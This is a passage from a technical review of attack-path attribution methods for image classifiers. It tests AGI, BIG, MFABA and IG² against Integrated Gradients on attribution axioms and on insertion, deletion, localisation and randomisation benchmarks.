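The total is also relative to the input where the attack ended. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the scores then divide up the output itself and the user can ignore the baseline. With two classes, an attack that stops at the decision boundary ends at a probability of about 0.5, so the scores add up to 0.4 for a prediction with probability 0.9 and to 0.1 for one with probability 0.6. Explaining the difference between the two logits instead of the probability would meet the recommendation, because that difference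 is zero at the boundary.

A correct total does not determine the individual scores, as the earlier attacks on x_1·x_2 showed. Sarpong and Commey regard scores from different baselines as valid answers to different questions. In an attack-path attribution, the attack determines which question the map answers, so a stronger attack can change the map even when the network and input stay the same.

### Sensitivity to a changed feature

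The sensitivity(a) axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues derive this from completeness, and Zhu and colleagues use the same argument for MFABA.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the argument needs a monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction. If only one feature differs between the endpoints of such a path, the others never move and score zero, so that feature gets the whole difference in output. Features can reverse direction on attack paths, and then completeness guarantees only that some feature has a nonzero score.

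The same function, x_1·x_2, gives a counterexample with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1). Only x_1 differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. If the path runs from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then to (1, 0) and finally to (1, 1), x_1 changes only while x_2 is zero. The derivative with respect to x_1 is also zero there, so x_1 receives an attribution of zero. The full attribution of 1 goes to x_2, even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still states the implication without the condition on the path.

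A different argument shows that the axiom holds for some attacks. If an attack follows steepest descent, in very small steps, on the same function that the map explains, then every change to a feature adds a positive amount to its attribution. Any feature whose value has changed by the end therefore has a positive attribution. This argument applies to MFABA, because the loss and the probability of the original class have gradients along the same line. It doesn't apply to AGI or IG², which follow the gradient of one function and explain another.

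The axiom rarely applies in practice. An attack on a photograph usually changes thousands of pixels, so the input and the baseline almost never differ in just one pixel.

### Features that the output ignores

Sensitivity(b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Attribution along an attack path satisfies it because the derivative with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere, so every product of derivative and movement is zero, however far the attack moved the feature.

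The last clause matters for IG², whose attack can change features that affect the hidden layer but not the output. Suppose the hidden layer is (x_1, x_2), the output is x_1 alone, and the reference example has a different x_2. The attack changes x_2 to match the reference, but IG² multiplies that change by a derivative of zero, so x_2 gets a score of zero. Zhuo and Ge also propose a simpler map, GradCFE, which subtracts the end of the path from the input. It gives x_2 a nonzero score in this example, so it satisfies the dummy axiom only for features that the hidden layer also ignores. The adversarial change therefore can't replace an attribution when the attack was guided by a different function from the one being explained.

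### Implementation invariance

Two networks can have different weights and layers and still give the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires that they also get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can reach either network by chance, such as through a different random initialisation, and that this should not affect the explanation.

The output gradient depends only on the function the network computes. An attack that uses only output gradients therefore follows the same path on both networks and gives the same scores. AGI and MFABA satisfy the axiom for this reason, though AGI must use the same random draw of wrong classes on both networks.

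The exception, which also affects IG, is a path that runs along a kink, such as the line x_1 = x_2 for max(x_1, x_2). Both x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) compute this function. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, the gradient it returns on that line is (1, 0) for the first expression and (0, 1) for the second, so the credit goes to different features.

The failure is more serious for IG² because it uses the last hidden layer. For example, networks A and B both output x_1 + x_2, but A keeps the two features separate in its hidden layer, while B stores only their sum. The input is (2, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

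| Network | Last hidden layer | End of the path | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x_1, x_2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| B | x_1 + x_2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In network A, the attack has to bring both features to zero. In network B, it only has to bring their sum to zero, which it does by lowering both equally. The same output function therefore gets two different explanations.

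Zhuo and Ge handle this by redefining the axiom so that two networks count as equivalent only if their hidden representations are equal for every input. IG² satisfies this weaker requirement, but it doesn't cover networks A and B or a common case in ReLU networks. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but a difference in that unit now counts 100 times as much in the squared distance that the attack minimises. Zhuo and Ge note that no redefinition is needed if the attack matches the output layer instead.

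### The dispute over symmetry

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues require equal scores for symmetric features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Wang and colleagues write that AGI should fail the symmetry axiom because its path is not straight. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On a path that raises x_1 first and then x_2, x_2 gets the whole score. They also write that the straight line would give both features a score of 1, but the scores must sum to 1, so equal scores would be 1/2 each. The example proves that a path that isn't straight can break symmetry, but the path it uses does not come from an attack.

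Zhuo and Ge prove that a path made of gradient steps preserves symmetry. If two symmetric features start with equal values, their derivatives are equal, so the attack moves them equally and their values stay equal. The same argument applies to every later step, so the product of derivative and movement at each step is the same for both features.

The function x_1·x_2 at (1, 1), with the boundary where the function reaches zero, shows when each side is right.

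| Attribution | End of the path | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient steps, L2 or L∞ | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same L2 steps after a random start at (1.05, 0.95) | (0.45, 0) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| One feature at a time, L1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| BIG | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

Exact gradient steps follow the diagonal, as expected from Zhuo and Ge's proof. A random start moves the attack off the diagonal, and the attack never returns because x_1² − x_2² stays constant along an L2 path. The scores in the table include the initial jump from (1, 1). Averaging over many random starts would restore the balance between the two features' scores, as long as mirrored starts such as (0.95, 1.05) and (1.05, 0.95) are equally likely.

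At (1, 1), the two features are tied, so an L1 attack has to pick one to change. If it lowers x_1, the derivative with respect to x_1 stays at 1 while the derivative with respect to x_2 falls, so the attack keeps lowering x_1 and assigns it all the attribution. Moving tied features together would prevent this.

BIG must also choose between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally close to the input. Wang and colleagues list BIG as symmetric, which is correct under the original definition. That definition applies only when the baseline values are also equal, and in both of these baselines they differ. For the same reason, the L1 attack and the random start don't violate the original definition. But Zhuo and Ge's definition, which depends only on the input, is more useful here because the user did not choose these baselines. Under their definition, BIG violates symmetry on this function and an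 exact gradient path satisfies it.

AGI can violate symmetry even when its path is straight. Zhuo and Ge's proof requires the function that guides the attack to be symmetric, but AGI is guided by a wrong class's output, which may not be symmetric. Suppose the original class's output is x_1·x_2, and the wrong class's output rises only when x_1 falls. The attack then lowers x_1 alone, from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and x_1 gets the entire score. This cannot happen with only two classes, because each probability is 1 minus the other.

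IG² has the same weakness, which is why Zhuo and Ge require both the hidden layer and the output to be symmetric. Suppose the output is x_1 + x_2, the hidden layer is (x_1, x_2) and the reference is (0, 1). Starting from (1, 1), the attack moves only x_1 because x_2 already matches the reference, so x_1 scores 1 and x_2 scores 0.

Sarpong and Commey make a claim about Guided IG similar to that of Wang and colleagues. They write that this variant of IG loses symmetry because it adapts its path to the gradients. That reason is not sufficient, since an exact gradient path also depends on the gradients but keeps symmetric features equal. Zhuo and Ge quote a proposition from the Guided IG paper that any path on which symmetric features stay equal preserves symmetry. Whether Guided IG preserves symmetry depends on how it treats features that tie.

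### Linearity

Linearity requires each feature's attribution for the sum of two score functions to equal the sum of its attributions for each function, and likewise for weighted sums. This always holds on a fixed path, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. An attack takes a different path for each function, so linearity fails even when the functions are linear.

Let an L2 attack lower each of the following functions along a path of length 1:

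| Function | Distance moved by x_1 | Distance moved by x_2 | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x_1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3x_1 + 4x_2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Linearity would require scores of 3 and 4 for the sum. The attack on the sum must split the same path length between the two features, so both scores are lower.

Letting each attack run until its function reaches zero corrects the total attribution but not how it is divided between the features. Starting from (1, 1), the separate functions again give (3, 0) and (0, 4), but their sum gives (2.52, 4.48) instead of (3, 4). BIG gives the same scores, because for a linear function the L2 attack goes straight to the closest boundary point. BIG therefore satisfies linearity only if the user keeps the same boundary point for every function, which defeats the purpose of BIG.

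An L∞ attack that moves every feature by 1 would give the correct scores of 3 and 4 here, but it violates linearity on other functions. It gives x_1 a score of 3 for the function 3x_1 and a score of 1 for −x_1, which add up to 4, but it gives x_1 a score of 2 for the summed function, 2x_1. This failure is general because linearity requires the scores for −F to be the negatives of the scores for F, but steepest descent never produces a negative score for either function. Every score would have to be zero, which contradicts completeness whenever the attack changes the output.

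This matters when explaining an ensemble, a model that averages the logits of several networks. With IG and a shared baseline, the ensemble's map is the average of the members' maps, but averaging maps computed along each member's own attack path gives the wrong result. Attacking the ensemble once and attributing every member's logit along that path fixes this. On the path for 3x_1 + 4x_2 in the table, 3x_1 contributes 1.8 and 4x_2 contributes 3.2, which add up to the attribution for the whole function.

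### Small changes to the input

Sarpong and Commey also list continuity, which requires that the scores not jump when the input changes slightly, and Lipschitz stability, a stricter property that limits how fast the scores can change. Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG itself lacks Lipschitz stability for a common class of functions.

For max(x_1, x_2), an attack path can give more stable scores than IG. With a zero baseline, IG gives x_1 a score of 1.01 at (1.01, 1) and 0 at (1, 1.01). An attack that lowers the larger feature in small steps makes the two equal and then alternates between them, so x_1 scores 0.51 at the first input and 0.50 at the second. For min(x_1, x_2), however, the same small change makes both methods move all the credit from one feature to the other. Scores from an untargeted attack can also jump because a slight change in the input may send the attack to a different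 wrong class.

### What the uniqueness theorems cover

The case for IG rests partly on claims that no other method satisfies the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues state that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They credit this result to Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), an economics paper on dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Friedman proved that every additive method of dividing the cost is a sum of path methods. In a related paper, he describes the methods that also satisfy the dummy axiom as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many path methods.

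Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In the cost problem, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature's value increases, so negative scores must be possible. Allowing them also allows paths that turn back, which the theorem excludes.

The function x_1·x_2 shows the difference. Suppose a path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Attribution along this path gives x_1 a score of −1 and x_2 a score of 2. It satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths can give x_1 a negative score, because raising either feature never lowers the function in the square. Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules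 out negative scores when the function never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input.

Steepest descent on the explained function passes this additional test because all its scores are non-negative, but the repaired theorem still doesn't cover it because it violates linearity. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. One combines linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom with a condition called symmetric monotonicity. Another includes affine scale invariance, which requires that the scores stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. Attack-path methods also violate this axiom, because the units affect how far each feature moves. Both sets include linearity, so no attack-path method can satisfy either.

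Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They take a path that leaves the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and find a stretch where x_1 exceeds x_2 while both rise from a to b. They then construct a symmetric function that changes only on this stretch, where it equals (x_1 − a)(x_2 − a). The two features' scores are the areas on either side of the path, which differ because the path lies on one side of the diagonal. The published function jumps where the larger feature reaches b, but capping both features at b removes the jump, and the proof still works.

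The proof depends on fixing the path first and then choosing a function that exposes it. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same assumption explicit by defining a path in terms of the input and the baseline, not the model. An attack draws its path only after the function is given, so a function designed to expose one path would produce another. The theorem therefore neither gives a reason to reject attack paths nor supports them, because it compares IG only with other paths fixed in advance.

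Even among fixed-path methods, IG is not the only one that satisfies all the axioms, despite the theorem's uniqueness claim. Lundstrom and colleagues report that Lerma and Lucas found others. The symmetry axiom applies only to features whose values match each other at both the start and the end of the path, so paths other than IG's can satisfy it. For example, let each feature cover its distance d in proportion to t^d, as t goes from 0 to 1. Features with the same start and end values then always move together. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), the path is the curve (2t², t), which divides the output of x_1·x_2 into 4/3 and 2/3, while IG gives 1 and 1.

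Averaging over several paths gives more candidate attribution methods. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the scores over every order. For min(x_1, x_2) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), it gives each feature 1/2, while IG gives x_1 the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

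### Methods against axioms

The table assumes that steps are short, that every run uses the same random draws, and that no path runs along a kink. Symmetry here means that symmetric features get equal scores whenever their input values are equal, even if their baseline values differ.

| Axiom | IG, zero baseline | BIG | MFABA | AGI | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | For each path, not for the combined map | Yes, for each reference |
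| Sensitivity(a) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the hidden layers match |
| Symmetry | Yes | Fails when boundary points tie | Yes | Only if the wrong classes are symmetric too | Only if the hidden layer is symmetric too |
| Linearity | Yes | No | No | No | No |

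## Testing the scores

Axioms can't show which of two maps is more accurate, because methods that satisfy the same axioms can rank the pixels of a photograph quite differently. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the prediction changes, compare the map with the outline of the object, randomize the network's weights to see whether the map changes, or build a problem where they already know which features matter.

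### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion test blacks out an image's pixels in order, starting with the highest score, and records the network's confidence in the original class after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, with the share of deleted pixels running from 0 to 1. If an image consists of four patches and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the test deletes them, the deletion score is about 0.21. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the original pixels in the same order, and is scored the same way. A good attribution map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

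Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels. Multiplying every attribution by ten changes neither score, so the tests can't show whether the attributions add up correctly or whether one pixel should have twice the attribution of another.

Deletion tests can expose a weakness of steepest-descent paths, which never produce negative attribution scores. For example, the linear model 3x_1 − x_2 + 0.5x_3 outputs 2.5 at the input (1, 1, 1). IG from a zero baseline ranks x_2 last, and setting the features to zero in IG's order changes the output to −0.5, −1 and then 0. An L∞ attack ranks x_2 second, and its order changes the output to −0.5, 0.5 and then 0. The attack's curve is higher because its order removes x_2, which is evidence against the class, earlier.

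Pan and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a blank image as the start of the insertion test.

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
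| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes has nearly twice IG's insertion score on both networks, but its deletion score is worse on both. Pan and colleagues give more weight to insertion because all the deletion scores are small and very small scores are less informative. They conclude that AGI is better at detecting meaningful objects.

The comparison with the saliency map is more troubling for AGI, because the map needs only one gradient and, on Inception-v3, beats AGI with 10 classes and trails AGI with 20 by only 0.024. Adding classes to AGI raises the insertion score and worsens the deletion score on both networks. Each extra class adds another map to the sum, so part of the gain may come from averaging out noise rather than from the attacks. Averaging the saliency maps of 20 slightly noisy copies of the image would test this.

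Noise could also explain why the two tests disagree. Blacking out scattered pixels can disrupt a network's prediction even if most of the object is still visible. Restoring scattered pixels to a blank image produces only isolated dots, which give a network little to recognise. A scattered map can therefore do well on deletion and badly on insertion, regardless of what each pixel contributes. In Pan and colleagues' examples, IG's maps are the scattered ones.

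Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested MFABA. The table gives the version of MFABA that uses normalised steps.

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.279 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| IG | 0.322 | 0.045 | 0.147 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
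| BIG | 0.484 | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.049 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
| AGI | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.370 | 0.038 | 0.291 | 0.032 |
| MFABA | 0.541 | 0.063 | 0.324 | 0.057 | 0.286 | 0.041 |

MFABA has the best insertion score on Inception-v3 and the worst deletion score of these methods on all three networks. On ResNet-50 and VGG16, AGI beats it on both tests. Zhu and colleagues consider these weaker results acceptable given MFABA's speed.

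AGI also appears in a comparison by a separate group, though not a neutral one. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, proposed a method of their own, IDG, which follows IG's straight line but weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing there. They tested 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class, on three networks. Besides insertion and deletion, they used two curves that restore pixels to a blurred image in growing batches. One records confidence and the other records whether the predicted class is correct. These are the results for ResNet152:

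| Method | Accuracy curve | Confidence curve | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.575 | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.202 |
| Left-IG | 0.616 | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.646 | 0.582 | 0.565 | 0.164 |
| AGI | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.577 | 0.190 |
| IDG | 0.718 | 0.659 | 0.615 | 0.118 |

Left-IG stops IG's path once the output reaches 90% of its final value. On all three networks, AGI beat IG, Left-IG and Guided IG on every test that restores pixels, but lost to Left-IG and Guided IG on every deletion test. IDG beat AGI on all twelve tests. IDG uses a straight line from a black image, so a high score on these tests doesn't require an attack path.

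It doesn't require completeness either. For F(x) = 2x, with baseline 0 and input 1, IDG multiplies the slope of 2 by the rate of change, also 2. The score is 4, although the output changes by only 2. This example contradicts Walker and colleagues' claim that IDG satisfies the same axioms as IG.

### How much depends on the set-up

The saliency map's insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.537 in the AGI paper and 0.279 in the MFABA paper. The method has no path, baseline or step size that could explain the difference. AGI's score is also lower in the MFABA paper, at 0.463 compared with 0.561, while IG's is higher, at 0.322 compared with 0.294. A harder set of images or a different blank image would probably have moved all three scores in the same direction. One possible cause is that one group ranked pixels by the signed derivative and the other by its absolute value, but neither group specifies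 which it used.

The gap of 0.258 between the two saliency-map results is more than three times MFABA's lead over AGI on the same network. AGI's score in its own paper is also higher than MFABA's best score in the MFABA paper. Scores from different papers therefore can't be combined into a meaningful ranking.

Even comparisons made within one paper don't always hold in another. On ResNet152, AGI's insertion lead over IG is 0.241 in Pan and colleagues' test, which starts from a blank image, and 0.060 in Walker and colleagues' test, which starts from a blurred one. IG has the better deletion score in the first paper, but AGI does in the second. The two groups used different images and probably different trained weights, so the starting image may not be the only cause of these differences.

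The ranking of AGI and IG on the accuracy curve also reverses between studies. Walker and colleagues put AGI ahead of IG by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the network. Zhu and colleagues report the area under the same kind of curve for three other networks, and IG is ahead of AGI on all three, though by only 0.0002 on Inception-v3.

Percentage gains are harder still to interpret. In the AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 32.62% over other attribution methods, in addition to the gain over AttEXplore itself. The size of a percentage gain depends on which score is treated as zero. A rise in insertion score from 0.40 to 0.43 is a gain of 7.5%, but if a random pixel order already scores 0.30, the same rise increases the advantage over chance from 0.10 to 0.13, a gain of 30%.

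### Does the test repeat the attack?

Deleting pixels, like an attack, changes an input so that the model's prediction fails. The resulting picture has black patches and lies off the data manifold, the region of input space that realistic photographs occupy, so the network's output on it may reveal little about how the network treats photographs.

IG's deletion score on Inception-v3 is 0.032. If the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line, that score means it reaches zero after the test has blacked out only about 7% of the pixels. A person would usually still recognise the object. A low deletion score may therefore mean that the map found a few sensitive pixels rather than the evidence the network normally relies on.

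The deletion test may be circular for attack-path attributions, because they rank pixels by how much they helped one attack and the test then checks whether those pixels help another. This should give attack-path methods an advantage, but the results don't show one. IG has a better deletion score than AGI on both networks in Pan and colleagues' test, and a better score than AGI, BIG and MFABA on all three networks in the MFABA paper.

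A different circularity may favour IG. With a black baseline, IG adds up the effects of fading the image to black, and the deletion test also replaces pixels with black. An attack makes smaller changes, brightening some pixels and darkening others. The deletion test also cannot detect IG's failure to credit black pixels, because replacing them with black changes nothing. Repeating the test with grey, blurred or random replacement pixels would show how much of IG's advantage depends on this shared use of black.

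The attack-based methods lead on insertion, so the suspicion matters more for that test. A blank image with a few restored pixels is as unnatural as a photograph with many pixels removed, and the network may respond to a pattern that would have no effect on any other network. AGI still leads IG when insertion starts from a blurred image, which is more realistic than a blank one, but by a smaller margin.

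Showing the partly restored pictures to a second network would help separate the possibilities. If both networks recognise the object, the pixels carry real evidence of it. If only the explained network does, the map reflects a quirk of that network. Such a map can still explain the network correctly, but it wouldn't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that AGI detects meaningful objects.

Retraining the network after removing the features avoids unnatural inputs, because the new network learns from data with the same gaps. But the test then measures whether a new network can learn the task from the remaining data, and that network may use features that the original one ignored.

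### Comparing the map with the object

A localisation test compares the map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object, and needs no deletion. Wang and colleagues used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures whose boxes covered less than 80% of the image. "Overlap" is the number of positive pixels inside the box divided by the number of pixels that are positive, inside the box, or both. "Energy" is the share of the total positive score that falls inside the box. "Positive share" is the sum of the positive scores inside the box divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores there.

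| Method | Overlap | Energy | Positive share | Energy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| IG | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first three columns of numbers are for a standard ResNet50, and the last is for one trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 3.0. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, slightly beats BIG on energy for the standard network, but BIG leads everywhere else in the table. BSM, which uses the gradient at a single boundary point, does no better than the ordinary saliency map.

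The standard network's scores are much less impressive when compared with those of uninformative maps. Suppose the boxes cover half the picture on average. A map of equally large scores with random signs would then get about 0.33 for overlap, 0.50 for energy and 0.50 for positive share, almost exactly the saliency map's results. A map that gave every pixel the same positive score, and so contained no information about the image, would get 0.50, 0.50 and 1, beating BIG on two of the three measures.

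BIG's high positive share is also partly due to how it is constructed, because scores measured from an attack's end point tend to be positive both inside and outside the box. The measure covers only the inside of the box, so it doesn't show whether the positive scores are concentrated there. BIG's energy score of 0.74 on the robust network is better evidence for the method, because it is well above 0.50 and above the other methods' scores.

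Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too large. More fundamentally, a box shows where the object is, not what the network uses. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map of its reasoning will have a poor localisation score.

Wang and colleagues checked one disputed map by editing the picture. The picture showed a black dog and a white dog, and the network predicted "Labrador retriever". IG with a black baseline credited the white dog, while BIG emphasised the black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog left it unchanged. This tests what the network relied on more directly than a bounding box does, but it covers only one picture.

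Zhuo and Ge used a measure with a clear chance level. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen pixel of the object has a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel, so an uninformative map gets 0.5. They also ran insertion and deletion tests. These are their results for ImageNet with Inception-v3:

| Method | Object above background | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.209 |
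| IG, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Expected IG | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.206 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.274 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

Expected IG, the expected-gradients method with baselines drawn from a dataset, is the fairest comparison for IG² in the table because Zhuo and Ge drew its baselines from the same distribution as IG²'s references. IG² scores much better than Expected IG on object ranking and insertion, but about the same on deletion.

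KernelSHAP estimates contributions by switching groups of pixels on and off. Zhuo and Ge divided each image into a 13 by 13 grid to keep the computation manageable, and they credit the coarse blocks for part of KernelSHAP's good localisation. The same effect could help any method whose maps are smooth.

IG² doesn't lead on every dataset. On maps of faulty semiconductor wafers, DeepSHAP beat it on object ranking, 0.863 to 0.849, and on deletion, 0.029 to 0.036. On photographs of faces, KernelSHAP had the better deletion score, 0.197 to 0.205, and Guided IG put slightly more of its total score on the relevant part of the face. On the text classifier, IG² led Expected IG by only 0.002 on insertion and 0.001 on deletion.

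The comparison also leaves out AGI and BIG, the path attributions closest to IG², so the results show an advantage over IG with ordinary baselines but not over other methods based on attacks. Zhuo and Ge describe IG² as the first path method in which the network determines both the path and the baseline, but AGI already had this property in 2021.

### Changing the path but not the end point

On the wafer maps, Zhuo and Ge also kept the end point of IG²'s path and changed only the route between it and the input, which is a version of the experiment most needed for attack-path methods.

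| End point | Route | Object above background | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight line | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| IG²'s end point | Straight line | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG²'s end point | IG²'s own path | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Most of the gain in insertion comes from IG²'s curved path, while nearly all the improvement in object ranking comes from replacing the black end point with IG²'s own. The insertion result is measured evidence that a curved path can help, which Pan and colleagues' few straightened heatmaps could not provide. But the test covers one small network and one kind of image, and IG²'s end point need not be close to the input, so the result may not extend to AGI or BIG.

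The route's effect on object ranking, 0.004, is also smaller than other differences in the same paper. For example, a straight line from training examples scores 0.810 in this experiment but 0.850 in the main comparison, where it is called Expected IG. The two probably used different training examples as baselines.

### Problems with a known answer

In a test with planted ground truth, the researcher decides in advance which features matter. Zhuo and Ge used XAI-BENCH, a collection of synthetic problems and measures. They drew five independent features from normal distributions and computed a label from three of them with step functions, so the other two were irrelevant. They then trained a small network on these data and explained its predictions.

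IG² came first on two of five measures in a comparison of seven methods, including random scores. These were the correlation of the scores with each feature's approximate effect on the output (0.610, against 0.596 for Expected IG) and a remove-and-retrain test (0.377, against 0.365). KernelSHAP correlated best with the true Shapley values (0.901, against 0.833 for IG²), as expected of a method designed to estimate them. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect over every order of adding the features. On another measure, which checks whether higher-ranked features bring larger improvements, random scores beat ordinary IG (0.458 against 0.440), so small differences on it mean little.

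An attribution explains the network, which may have learned the planted rule behind the labels imperfectly or given some weight to the irrelevant features. Step functions make this worse for gradient methods, because the true rule's slope is zero almost everywhere and the gradients only reflect how the network smoothed over the jumps.

A planted cue would be a better test of attack-path attributions. One could stamp a small coloured patch on every training picture of one class, train the network, and confirm that adding or removing the patch flips its prediction. The attribution should then concentrate on the patch. But an attack might succeed through tiny changes spread over the whole picture, and its attribution map would then show where the network is easy to fool rather than what normally decides its prediction.

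### Scrambling the network or the labels

A randomisation check tests whether a map depends on the network. Some attribution methods produce convincing outlines only because they detect edges in the photograph. If replacing the trained weights with random ones leaves the map almost unchanged, the map can't explain what the network learned. A related check changes the labels, which should also change the map.

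Pan and colleagues report that AGI passes both checks, while Guided Backpropagation, which propagates only positive gradients, fails the label check. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps, with no numerical measure of similarity. They also raised the lowest 80% of scores to a common value for display, so a reader can't see whether most of the map changed. It is also unclear whether they retrained the network on random labels or only explained a different label, which would be a much weaker check.

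Passing both checks would not show that the scores are right, because a program that filled the map with random numbers, seeded with the weights and the label, would also pass. With an attack path, scrambling the weights changes both the path and the gradients along it, so a changed map could be due to either. Computing the map with the trained network's path and the scrambled network's gradients, and then the reverse, would separate their effects.

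### Speed and numerical error

In the MFABA paper's ImageNet timings, MFABA processed 51.6 images per second and AGI processed 0.28, a ratio of 181. Most of the difference comes from the number of gradients each method computes. With 20 classes, 20 steps and two gradients per step, AGI can need 800 gradients per image, while MFABA usually stops within 10 steps. Zhu and colleagues also processed as many images at once as the graphics card could hold, which helped MFABA because it needs less memory.

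Batching also affects AGI's speed. Pan and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image when they ran the attacks one after another, but estimate that running them in parallel would take less than a second. IG² took 108 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 8.1 seconds for IG on the same hardware. In the MFABA test, IG needed only about 0.15 seconds per image, so speeds from different papers aren't comparable, and neither are insertion scores.

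Zhu and colleagues also report an "error rate" for completeness:

error rate = | Σ_i A_i / (L(x_n) − L(x_0)) |

Here A_i is the score of feature i, x_0 is the original input and x_n is the end of the attack. For a perfect attribution, the sum of the scores equals the change in loss, so this formula gives 1, not 0. Zhu and colleagues treat lower values as better and report 0.01165 for MFABA on ImageNet. Under the formula as written, the scores would add up to only about 1% of the change in loss. Zhu and colleagues probably subtracted 1 from the ratio before taking the absolute value, which would make the error about 1%.

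With that correction, averaging the gradients at both ends of each step lowers the error from 2.1% to 1.2% on ImageNet and from 10.2% to 4.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the reported error falls from 26.1% to 1.2%, but the final figure, 0.01165, is identical to the one for ImageNet even though the network and dataset differ, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### Missing controls

The image tests of AGI, MFABA, BIG, IG² and IDG include no random pixel order, so their insertion and deletion scores have no chance level to be compared with. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture would be another useful control. It ignores the network, but it could still do well on both insertion and localisation because photographers tend to put their subject near the centre. Blurring every method's map by the same amount before the test would show how much of a method's lead comes from smoothness.

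The most useful control for an attack path is a random route with the same number and size of steps but random signs. If maps from these routes scored nearly as well, the attack's choice of direction would contribute little to the score. A fair comparison should also allow each method the same number of gradients. AGI can use 800, while Walker and colleagues ran IG with 50 steps.

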